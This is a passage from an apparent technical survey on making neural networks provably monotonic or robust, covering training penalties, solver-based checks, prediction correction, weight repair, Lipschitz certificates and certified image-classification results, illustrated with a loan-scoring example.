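where g is a network with non-negative weights and A† converts its output back into a hidden state. In the chosen coordinates, the result is Ah + g(Ah). If one hidden state is at least as high as another in every coordinate, it therefore remains so after passing through the sublayer. This is a full guarantee for each feed-forward sublayer, but only in the coordinates that A defines. Attention, normalisation and the other parts of the model are unconstrained, and the complete model has no monotonicity guarantee. In particular, nothing guarantees that adding a safety instruction to a prompt makes the answer at least as safe.

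In tests on news summarization, the constrained model was more resistant to HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose up to five tokens to replace. The attack succeeded on 19 of 100 articles, compared with 63 for a model with the same fine-tuning but no constraint. Summary quality fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

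These results may overstate the improvement. Cooper and colleagues attribute it to the constraint weakening the gradients that HotFlip relies on, so an attack that doesn't use gradients might still find damaging replacements. Their other attack, which puts the same short sequence of tokens before every article, barely affected any of the models, so it gives little evidence either way. They also present the method as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, but they tested attacks only on summarisation.

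## Can an ordinary network be trained or corrected until the property holds?

An ordinary ReLU network has no restrictions on its weights, so nothing in its design prevents it from violating the property. Developers can discourage violations during training, but this does not guarantee that the property holds. To guarantee it, they can alternate between training the network and trying to prove the property, correct each prediction as the network makes it, or change the weights of the finished network. These methods require computation at different stages, and some may fail.

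### Penalties at sampled points

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the network's prediction errors. A penalty adds to the loss whenever the network breaks the property at the points under study. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, designed a recent penalty for monotonicity. It handles each batch of training examples and each monotone feature as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the network's predictions, as a function of the feature.
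2. Sort the examples by prediction.
3. For each step from one example to the next, compare the rise in the prediction with the rise in the line.
4. If the prediction rises by less than the line, square the shortfall and add it to the penalty.

Salim and colleagues mainly aimed to improve accuracy. They tested four network designs with each of five monotone features on ride-hailing data from Chicago. With the best of five penalty strengths for each of the 20 combinations, the mean squared error fell in 19, by up to 36%, but the mean absolute error rose in eight.

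A penalty of zero doesn't show that the network is monotonic, even on the batch. If a network with one feature outputs −x, the fitted line falls at the same rate, so no step falls short of it and the penalty is zero. A network that outputs √x is monotonic but gets a positive penalty, because it rises more slowly than the line at high values of x. The penalty also compares examples that differ in their other features, while monotonicity concerns inputs whose other features are equal.

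A penalty on negative slopes matches the definition better, but it still covers only the sampled points. Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 new random points at every training step and argue that thousands of steps cover the domain well, but like random testing, this can easily miss a small violation. Training also balances the penalty against accuracy, so it may leave violations it has already found.

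### Raising the penalty until a proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues therefore use the penalty only to produce a candidate network, which a MIP solver then checks over the whole domain. They start with a penalty weight of λ = 1. If the check fails, they multiply λ by 10 and train again.

The check looks for the smallest slope in any monotone feature. In a network with one hidden layer, feature ℓ feeds into neuron i with weight w_iℓ, and neuron i feeds into the output with weight a_i. The slope in feature ℓ is the sum of a_i·w_iℓ over the neurons that are on. As before, each unstable neuron has a 0-or-1 variable that records whether it is on. The network passes if the solver proves that the smallest slope isn't negative.

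In the worked example, the first neuron is always on, so the slope in age is 1 − a, where a is 1 if the second neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The minimum slope is 0, so the network passes. The network g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which looked monotonic in single-feature plots, fails. Its slope is 1 − 3 = −2 wherever x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 1.

Training often ended with a minimum slope just below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small safety margin, b. But the printed formula squares max(b, −slope), which for positive b stops pushing the slope up once the slope exceeds −b, and so still allows small violations. The intended penalty presumably continues until the slope reaches +b.

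For a network with 100 neurons in the first layer, the check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Inspecting only the signs of the weights could not have certified the networks that passed. In one of them, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the monotone features to the output.

### Why deep networks need a stricter test

In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over all paths through the layers, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. Liu and colleagues give each path its own 0-or-1 variable, so three hidden layers of 20 neurons need 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 variables, which they consider too many for a solver. The number is this large because they write the slope as a sum over paths. Comparing two copies of the network would take at most 120 such variables, one per neuron in each copy, although that problem can still be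 slow to solve.

One way to check that a network is monotonic is to split it into two-layer blocks and check each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network, because a rise in a block's inputs never lowers its outputs. The check on each later block covers the range of values that the previous block can produce.

This test can reject a monotonic network. Suppose the first block turns income x into two values, p = 2x and q = x, and the second block outputs p − q. The network's output is x, which is monotonic. But the second block fails the test because its output falls when q rises and p stays the same. The test lets p and q vary separately, although p is always twice q in the network.

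To avoid such rejections, Liu and colleagues penalise negative slopes in every block during training. This steers training towards networks that can pass the test, but it also excludes some monotonic networks. Features with no monotonicity requirement stay unconstrained because they have separate neurons that receive no input from the monotone features.

The method produced certified networks on all four data sets tested, but no theorem ensures that the loop ends. A very large λ sometimes made training fail until the learning rate was lowered enough. Once a network passes, the guarantee requires no further computation, so predictions are as fast as in any other network of that size.

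On COMPAS, the certified network reached 68.8% accuracy, which beat the 67.3% of a network of the same structure with non-negative weights but not the later result for non-negative weights with sigmoid activations. An ordinary architecture showed its clearest advantage on chest X-rays, where the developers could train the image-processing layers together with the rest. This gave 66.3% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when they left those layers unchanged and 65.4% for a deep lattice network that used fixed image features.

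Architectures that are monotonic by design have since matched or beaten this method on tabular data without needing any check. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) extends the idea to functions that both rise and fall. The network's output is one monotonic subnetwork's output minus another's. Over any box of inputs, it can't exceed the first subnetwork's value at the top corner minus the second's at the bottom corner. Swapping the corners gives a lower limit. Training penalises the gap between these limits over a box around each training point. Unlike a penalty at sampled points, the limits cover every input in the box, but they don't prove that the output is monotonic.

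### Correcting each prediction

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) describes how to correct a network's outputs without changing the network. The tool, COMET, returns the value of a *monotonic envelope*, a monotonic function that either never falls below the network's function or never rises above it.

The upper envelope at an input x is the largest output that the network gives to any input x' in the domain that satisfies two conditions:

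- x' is no higher than x in any monotone feature.
- x' equals x in every other feature.

The input x is one of the candidates, so the upper envelope is never below the network's output. The lower envelope is the smallest output among inputs that are no lower than x in the monotone features.

The upper envelope is monotonic for any network, however badly the network itself violates monotonicity. Suppose y is at least as high as x in the monotone features and equal to it in the rest. Every candidate for x is then also a candidate for y, so the maximum over y's candidates is at least as high as the maximum over x's. The proof for the lower envelope is the same, except that raising a monotone feature removes candidates from a minimum, which can't lower it.

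The network g shows what the envelopes do when both features are monotone:

| Applicant | Network's score | Highest score when lowering only one feature | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The middle column shows why the search must vary all monotone features together. Lowering one feature at a time gives the second applicant 2.6 and the last one 2, although the last applicant is higher in both features. Sivaraman and colleagues prove that the joint search avoids such violations of monotonicity.

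Both envelopes are monotonic, but they can be very different. The upper one gives everybody a score of 3, because the false peak at (0, 0) raises the score of every applicant above it. The lower one keeps the differences among applicants with x1 + x2 above 1. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better, and it must use the same one for everybody. If it gave the first applicant the upper value and the last applicant the lower value, their scores would be 3 and 2, which would violate monotonicity again.

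Writing down the whole envelope would be impractical, so COMET computes its value only for the given input. This takes one query per prediction to an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula and, in the version used here, can also maximise a quantity. The query is easier than checking the whole network because the applicant's other features are fixed and only the monotone ones can vary.

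On the Auto MPG fuel-economy data, this added a few seconds per prediction. Finding the worst pair of inputs in the whole domain for a single monotone feature took 48.29 minutes. The network had three layers of 12 neurons, and the time per prediction grew with network size. If each prediction took three seconds, scoring a million applicants would take about 35 days on one machine.

Ordinary networks often violate monotonicity, so the correction matters. The table below counts a test point as a violation if it breaks monotonicity when paired with at least one input in the domain, even one that isn't in the data. The last column adds a second training method, described below.

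| Data set and monotone features | Test points with a violation | Ordinary network | Envelope | Retrained network with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement, horsepower | 54.7% | error 9.33 | error 9.63 | error 8.81 |
| Boston house prices: crime rate | 16.5% | error 14.37 | error 14.02 | error 11.07 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.9% | 85% correct | 85% correct | 86% correct |
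| Adult income: weekly hours | 19.6% | 84% correct | 84% correct | 84% correct |

The envelope changed accuracy very little, even on the heart data, where almost every patient was part of some violation. The errors in the first two rows varied by about two to three points between random splits of the data, so small differences there mean little.

The second method retrains the network on its own violations. For each training point, COMET finds the inputs that determine the two envelopes and adds them to the training data. These inputs have no true labels, so for a numerical target, COMET labels the training point and both added inputs with the average of the network's three predictions. For a yes-or-no target, it gives both added inputs the training point's label. Sivaraman and colleagues found that retraining reduced violations among test points by 62% on average. Retraining removed them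 completely in only some cases, so the guarantee still comes from the envelope.

COMET always succeeds in principle, since the solver eventually finds the exact maximum for any ReLU network. In practice, a query may take too long for the application. If a query times out, returning the uncorrected score could bring back a violation, so the lender would need another way to handle that applicant.

Later networks with built-in monotonicity don't need the solver and appear to be more accurate. The best design in Sartor and colleagues' comparison beat COMET on both Auto MPG and the heart data. The two studies report the same results for min-max and deep lattice networks, so they probably used the same tests. COMET remains useful for a lender who can't replace or retrain an existing network.

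### Repairing the finished weights

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes the weights of a trained network to make it globally robust. It needs no training data, which helps if the network comes from another company.

If two inputs are at most δ apart but their outputs differ by more than ε, the average slope between them is more than ε/δ. The slope must then exceed ε/δ somewhere on the line that joins them, so a network whose slope never exceeds ε/δ has no violations. A network with a steeper section can also have no violations, because that section may be too short to change the output by more than ε.

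A ReLU network has a constant slope within each linear region, meaning a set of inputs that share one on/off pattern. REGLO can therefore search for steep regions instead of pairs of inputs:

1. A MIP finds the region with the steepest slope. REGLO records it, excludes its on/off pattern and searches again, until no slope above the threshold remains or the list reaches a set length. The threshold is ε divided by the diameter of the set of allowed input changes, here 2δ. This is lower than ε/δ and therefore still safe.
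2. For each recorded region, the difference-tracking verifier of Wang and colleagues bounds how much the last hidden layer can change when an input in that region moves by an allowed amount.
3. An optimiser finds the smallest change to the output layer's weights that keeps the output difference within ε for all these inputs.
4. The new weights may have made other regions steeper, so REGLO searches again. It keeps the earlier regions in the problem, so a later repair can't undo an earlier one.

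Changing only the output layer leaves every neuron's on/off pattern unchanged, so the regions stay where they are. It also makes step 3 a convex problem, so any local optimum is the best solution overall. A solution always exists, because setting all output weights to zero makes the network constant. The full search eventually ends because the number of regions is finite.

Suppose a lender wants scores in the worked example to change by at most 0.15 when δ = 0.1. The current maximum change is 0.2. With exact bounds, the smallest repair lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.75, so every score falls by a quarter. The score of the applicant at (0.6, 0.2) falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If the lender keeps the approval cut-off at 1, it now rejects this applicant, whom it would have approved before the repair.

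Fu and colleagues' proof that the finished network satisfies the property everywhere has a gap. It covers pairs of inputs with at least one in a repaired region and pairs whose connecting line avoids steep regions, but not pairs on opposite sides of a repaired region that is still steep.

For example, let δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 1. Suppose the score depends only on income. It rises with slope 1 from 0.45 to 0.5, rises by 0.15 over a tiny interval around 0.5, rises with slope 1 again until 0.55, and is flat elsewhere. From any point in the tiny interval, a move of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2, so this region passes. No other region exceeds the threshold. Yet the scores at 0.45 and 0.55, which are only δ apart, differ by almost 0.25, which is more than ε.

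The two outputs for such a pair differ by at most 2ε, because both inputs are within δ of a point in the repaired region and each output differs from the output at that point by at most ε. Running REGLO with half the intended ε would restore the guarantee, as would a successful check of the finished network by a separate verifier.

In the experiments on the German credit data and on traffic signs, Fu and colleagues sampled points at random and repaired 30 of the areas they found instead of running the full search, so these runs came with no full guarantee. On the credit data, they wanted a change in age to alter the output by at most 0.01. When the repair covered all ages, the verifier's upper bound on the change fell from 12.5 to 0.29. An attack still found a change of 0.028, above the limit, although the share of violating pairs rounded to 0.0%. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%, or to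 69.3% when they restricted the repair to ages 25 to 54.

The traffic-sign results were similar. The verifier's bound fell from over 230 to between 2.3 and 7.6 for the three kinds of sign reported, still above the target of 0.5. The attack found no violation, so the property was neither proved nor disproved.

REGLO did better on three security data sets, where Fu and colleagues report that the repaired networks satisfied the property. They compared REGLO with VGRP, an earlier method that alternates between training a tree-like classifier and fixing its violations.

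| Data set | Features | REGLO: time, accuracy | VGRP: time, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cryptocurrency mining | 7 | 3.11 s, 98.19% | 138.9 min, 98.10% |
| Twitter spam accounts | 15 | 3.5 min, 93.08% | stopped after 24 h, 92.20% |
| Twitter spam links | 25 | 8.7 min, 98.60% | 129.5 min, 96.50% |

REGLO does all its computation once, before the network goes into use. A repair always exists, but it may ruin the predictions, and the full search can take too long on a large network.

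Repair is harder when any layer may change. Wurm considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network satisfy an interval property. The same new weights must work for every input, so a solver has to search over both weights and inputs. If the weights come from a finite grid, Wurm places the problem one level above NP and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem at that level. With continuous weights, the new weights multiply values that also depend on the input, and the problem is in a class that is probably harder still. REGLO avoids this difficulty by changing only the output layer, with no limit on how many of its weights change.

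Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, also change earlier layers, but their guarantee is only local. Their tool, ProF, takes a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. It groups each person with everyone who differs from them only in protected attributes, and computes intervals that contain the last hidden layer's values for the whole group. Gradient training narrows these intervals, and a MIP then adjusts the output layer until everyone in each group gets the same decision. The proof covers only these groups. Across the full input space, measured unfairness fell by an average of 93.16%, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier method.

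## How can robustness be guaranteed for every input?

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how quickly its output can change, so it can be used to prove robustness for every input without searching for a violating pair. A score with Lipschitz constant K is (δ, ε)-globally robust for every ε above K·δ. Guaranteeing robust labels takes another step, because even a slowly changing score crosses the cut-off somewhere, so nearby inputs can get different labels.

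### Turning a slope limit into a safe label

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Let that class be j, let i be any other class, and suppose their logits have Lipschitz constants K_j and K_i. If the input moves by at most δ, logit j falls by at most K_j·δ and logit i rises by at most K_i·δ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most (K_i + K_j)·δ. If the gap is larger than this for every i, the label can't change, a guarantee called a *margin certificate*. Equivalently, the label is safe within a radius equal to the smallest value, over all i, of the gap divided by K_i + K_j.

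The rule assumes that both logits change in the worst direction at their maximum rates, which may be impossible. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) therefore uses a separate constant for each pair of classes, which limits how fast the gap between their logits can change.

In the worked example, let "approve" again have the logit f(x) − 1 and "reject" the logit 0. If distance is the largest change in any feature (the *maximum norm*), the constants are 2 and 0. The applicant at (0.6, 0.2) scores 1.2, so the gap is 0.2 and the safe radius is 0.1. At (0.9, 0.2), the score is 1.8 and the radius is 0.4. Each certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Both radii are exact here, because cutting income by 0.1 for the first applicant or 0.4 for the second brings the score to the cut-off.

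For images, researchers more often use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A single constant L can then cover the whole list of logits. If one logit falls by a and another rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L·δ)², so the gap between them shrinks by at most √2·L·δ, which happens when a and b are equal. The safe radius is therefore the gap divided by √2·L, the rule given in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). Under the maximum norm, the divisor is 2·L.

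A large gap can't certify robustness without a known constant. Multiplying all logits by 10 makes both the gaps and the constant ten times larger, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, yet the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

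### Multiplying the layers' norms

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, but any upper bound on it gives valid certificates. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's *norm* is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input. This product bounds the constant of the whole network because ReLU never enlarges a change.

Under the maximum norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its neurons. In the worked example, both first-layer neurons have two weights of size 1, so the norm is 2. The output layer adds the two neurons' outputs, each with weight 1, so its norm is also 2. The product of the norms is 4, but the true constant is 2, because the output layer doubles a change only if both neurons change fully in the same direction, which the first layer can't make happen. With the bound of 4, the applicant at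 (0.6, 0.2) gets a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

For Euclidean distance, each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a bound of 2. This bound is exact because the first layer stretches every change by √2, including one that reaches the output layer in the direction that layer stretches most.

Overestimates multiply across the layers of a deep network. If each of ten layers doubles the estimate unnecessarily, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 1,000 times too large. Leino and colleagues got a bound above ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With their own training method, they got a bound of 15.8 for a network whose true constant was at least 11.0. The bound must never fall below the true constant, but Tobler and colleagues found a certifier whose bound did.

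### Letting the network abstain

The training method of Leino and colleagues makes the certificate part of the network. Their GloRo networks add an abstention class, ⊥. If y_i is the logit of class i and j is the winning class, the logit of ⊥ is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·δ over all rivals i.

The value y_⊥ is the strongest rival class's logit after the worst possible input change of size δ, with any drop in the top class's logit added to the rival's. The network returns a label only if the top class's logit is higher than y_⊥. When it does, the margin rule guarantees that the original network gives the same label to every input within δ of this one.

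To ensure that no two inputs within δ of each other get different labels, the developer builds y_⊥ with δ/2. Suppose x and x' are at most δ apart and y_⊥ gives both a label. Their midpoint is within δ/2 of each. Since y_⊥ didn't abstain at either input, the original network gives the midpoint the same label as x and the same label as x', so the two labels are equal.

Suppose the lender wants this guarantee for δ = 0.1. With δ/2 = 0.05 and a constant of 2, the gap must exceed 0.1. The network approves scores above 1.1, rejects scores below 0.9 and abstains in between. The neighbouring applicants at (5/11, 5/11) and (6/11, 6/11), who received different decisions under the original cut-off, score about 0.91 and 1.09, so the network now abstains on both. If applicants were spread evenly over the square, the network would abstain on 14.5% of them. With the product bound of 4, it would abstain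 on 28%, so a loose bound keeps the guarantee valid but leaves more applicants without a decision.

The developer computes the bound on the slope once, after training, and it applies to every possible input. Whether a particular input gets a label depends on that input's gap. A network that always abstains satisfies the guarantee, so researchers also report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that get the correct label with a certificate for a stated radius. A certified label can still be wrong, and if an applicant gets one, the network provably gives the same wrong label to that applicant's close neighbours.

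As with confidence thresholds, the guarantee protects applicants only if the lender doesn't treat an abstention as a rejection.

A GloRo network can be trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. No training example has ⊥ (abstain) as its correct label, so the loss penalises every abstention on the training data. The logit of ⊥ depends on the network's Lipschitz constants, which depend on the weights, so training can reduce the loss by widening the gaps between logits or by lowering the constants. Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss that adds the usual prediction error to λ times a measure of how much including ⊥ changes the output probabilities. A larger λ puts more weight on certificates.

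A local constant, computed around each input, can give larger radii than a global constant when a network is flat near real data and steep only where no data lie. Leino and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears if we can choose the network. For any finite set of points that one classifier certifies with local constants, another classifier gives the same labels and certifies all the points with its global constant. The second classifier's score rises at a fixed rate with distance from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

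### Layers that preserve length

Most later designs fix the constant in advance. If every layer has norm at most 1, the whole network's constant is also at most 1, and the certificate needs no separate estimate of it. But the certificates can be too weak to be useful if the layers shrink changes too much. If each layer shrinks a change by 10%, only about 3% of it remains after 32 layers, so the network is much flatter than its bound allows and its gaps are small.

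An *orthogonal* weight matrix avoids this because it preserves the length of every change. With two inputs, it is a rotation or a reflection. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to train such matrices:

- **A penalty** on the distance from orthogonality. It brings the matrix close but doesn't make it exactly orthogonal.
- **A formula** that turns any free numbers into an orthogonal matrix. With two inputs, for example, the free number can be an angle, and the matrix rotates by that angle.
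- **A special training step** that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, for instance by multiplying the current matrix by a small rotation.

The activation also affects how tight the bound is. ReLU maps every negative number to zero, which can make the bound loose even in a tiny network. For example, we can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has two layers of norm √2 and so a product bound of 2, although the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives only |x|/2. Norm-preserving activations don't have this problem. One of them, MaxMin, takes values in pairs and puts the larger first. Another takes the absolute value of some neurons and leaves the rest unchanged.

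Convolutions, which compute each pixel's new value from a small window of neighbours, are harder to constrain. If the window is no wider than about half the image, a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves length only if its window has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states this result without the limit on window size, but on a row of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve length.

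LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block moves a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and orthogonal matrices mix the channels. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

### Why ordinary residual connections don't fit

Many deep networks use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). If g has norm 1, a change in x can pass through both terms and double in size. For 32 such blocks, the product bound is 2^32, or about four billion.

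Averaging the two routes, (x + g(x))/2, brings the bound back to 1, but it can shrink changes badly. If g turns a change by 90 degrees, averaging leaves it 0.71 times as long. After 32 such blocks, 1/65,536 of its length is left.

Some designs solve the problem by subtracting a carefully scaled term. One layer that Brau and colleagues describe computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀ·ReLU(θx + b),

where θ is a weight matrix, θᵀ is its transpose and ‖θ‖ is its norm. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1. In general, for any fixed on/off pattern, θᵀ·ReLU(θx + b)/‖θ‖² scales changes by factors between 0 and 1, along suitable perpendicular directions. Subtracting twice these factors from 1 gives factors between −1 and 1, so no change grows. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks of norm 1 can approximate every function with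 one output and slope at most 1.

Attention layers are a bigger obstacle. They multiply parts of the input by weights that also depend on the input, so their slope has no limit over all inputs. The slope does have a limit on a bounded box, but that limit can still be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

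### Certified results on images

LipNeXt, from January 2026, appears to have the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 for deterministic certificates under Euclidean distance. The table compares it with BRONet, from 2025, using the figures that Hu and colleagues report for both. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. "Extra data" means additional training pictures from an image generator. Times are for one pass through the training data on a machine with eight H100 processors.

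| Data set and network | Parameters | Extra data | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 10.5 |
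| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 17.8 |

Each pass takes 17.8 minutes, so 100 passes take about 30 hours. Without extra data, LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points on ImageNet at the smaller radius. Its lead over BRONet with extra data is only half a point, and LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters.

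The radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.65 of a step each. A lender with 13 features loses much less when converting a Euclidean radius into a limit on each feature. A radius of 0.37 covers changes of 0.1 in every feature at once, because √13 is about 3.6.

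### Certified training protects regions around the data

*Certified training* usually starts with an ordinary network and draws a small region around each training point. At every training step, it computes an over-approximation of the outputs on that region and lowers the worst loss that the over-approximation allows. The simplest version computes an interval for each neuron's output from the intervals of its inputs. Around the applicant at (0.6, 0.2) with δ = 0.1, the outputs of the worked example's two neurons range from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.6. Interval bounds put the score between 0.8 and 1.6, although its true range is 1.0 to 1.4. These bounds can't certify the approval, so training would adjust the weights until they could.

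This gives a bound for each region the method analyses and none elsewhere, so the lender has to run the analysis again for each new applicant. Leino and colleagues note that the combined system would still be globally robust if it refused to answer whenever the analysis failed. With regions of radius δ/2, the midpoint argument works as before. But the lender has no slope limit established in advance, and each decision includes a local proof.

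Leino and colleagues measured the difference in 2021. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds with their global bound. It took 5.8 seconds with BCP, a certified-training method that uses local Lipschitz bounds, and 42 minutes with KW, which uses a convex over-approximation. The GloRo network also had the highest certified accuracy, at 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for BCP and 50.9% for KW.

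*Randomised smoothing* turns any existing classifier into one with a limited slope. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. After a standard rescaling of the class probabilities, the averaged classifier's slope is at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, however steep the original network was. A program can't compute these probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from thousands of noisy runs. This falls short of a full guarantee because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues put at under 0.1% in typical use.

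### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where this is unavoidable. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features equals a tiny number η times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

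A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the weak features' average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can flip that sign, and accuracy falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. To be right 99% of the time, it has to be right in most of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is misleading, so it must follow the weak features against the strong one. The attacker can then fool it by reversing the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%, even with unlimited training data. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum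 learning algorithms* (2026) extends the example to a wider family of models.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes overlap in this example but hardly overlap in common image data sets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the corresponding difference is 0.094 once three bad examples out of 73,257 are removed.

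If two classes are at least 2r apart, a function of small slope can separate them:

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class)/(2r).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the slope of f is at most 1/r. At a positive example, the distance to the positive class is 0 and the distance to the negative class is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Likewise, f is at most −1 at a negative example. The sign of f is therefore correct at every data point and can't change within a distance less than r of that point. This slope limit holds over the whole input space, although Yang and colleagues needed it only near the data.

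The formula requires knowing the full extent of both classes, which a training set doesn't show. In practice, Yang and colleagues still found a large gap. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% test accuracy but 0% under attack. The most robust network trained without extra regularisation had 84.5% test accuracy and 48.6% under attack. It labelled 98.9% of the unaltered training images correctly, so its main weakness was with images it hadn't seen.

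Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that a slope limit alone can't reduce a classifier's accuracy, because dividing all logits by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a function with constant 1 and the same labels. They also trained a network with constant 1 to reproduce random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. They attribute the poor accuracy of many such networks to the loss. With a limited slope, the logits can't become large enough to bring cross-entropy close to 0, so training keeps enlarging the gaps between logits on examples that are already classified correctly. Multiplying the logits by a larger number before computing the loss shifts the priority back to accuracy.

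Larger certificates can still lower accuracy. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest average certificate, counting certificates on wrong answers as negative, can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes don't overlap. The effect is milder for LipNeXt on ImageNet, where training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

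Which side is right therefore depends on the data and the radius. If inputs from different classes are less than 2δ apart, no classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust at radius δ. Lenders are likely to have such data, since two applicants with identical forms may differ in whether they repay. For standard image data at small radii, a shortage of training data seems the better explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, and Brau and colleagues summarise its estimate for CIFAR-10 as about 5% more certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. Generated images also raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%.

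### The maximum norm needs different neurons

Limiting each layer's norm works much less well when the distance between two inputs is measured by the largest change in any single feature. The absolute values of a neuron's weights can then add up to at most 1, so a neuron can give a weight of 1 to either income or age, or 0.5 to each, but not 1 to both.

This rules out an exact bound for the worked example, so no standard ReLU network can compute its score with a product bound of 2. The score rises by 2 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), the most a constant of 2 allows. If the network's layer norms multiplied to 2, every neuron that affects the output would have to respond fully to income, leaving no weight for age. The score then couldn't depend on age, but it rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (0, 1).

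Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove a more general limit. It applies to networks with layers of maximum norm at most 1 and any activation that acts on each neuron separately and never enlarges a change. However large such a network is, its error in approximating max(x1, x2) reaches at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square. The linear function (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/4 already has a worst-case error of 1/4, so adding neurons can't reduce the worst-case error further.

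The problem gets worse with more features. Suppose a lender flags an applicant if any of d yes-or-no features is "yes". Any two different applicants differ by 1 in some feature, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can certify every applicant with a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard network with the same constant can't certify all of them with a radius above 1/(2d), which is less than 0.04 for 13 features.

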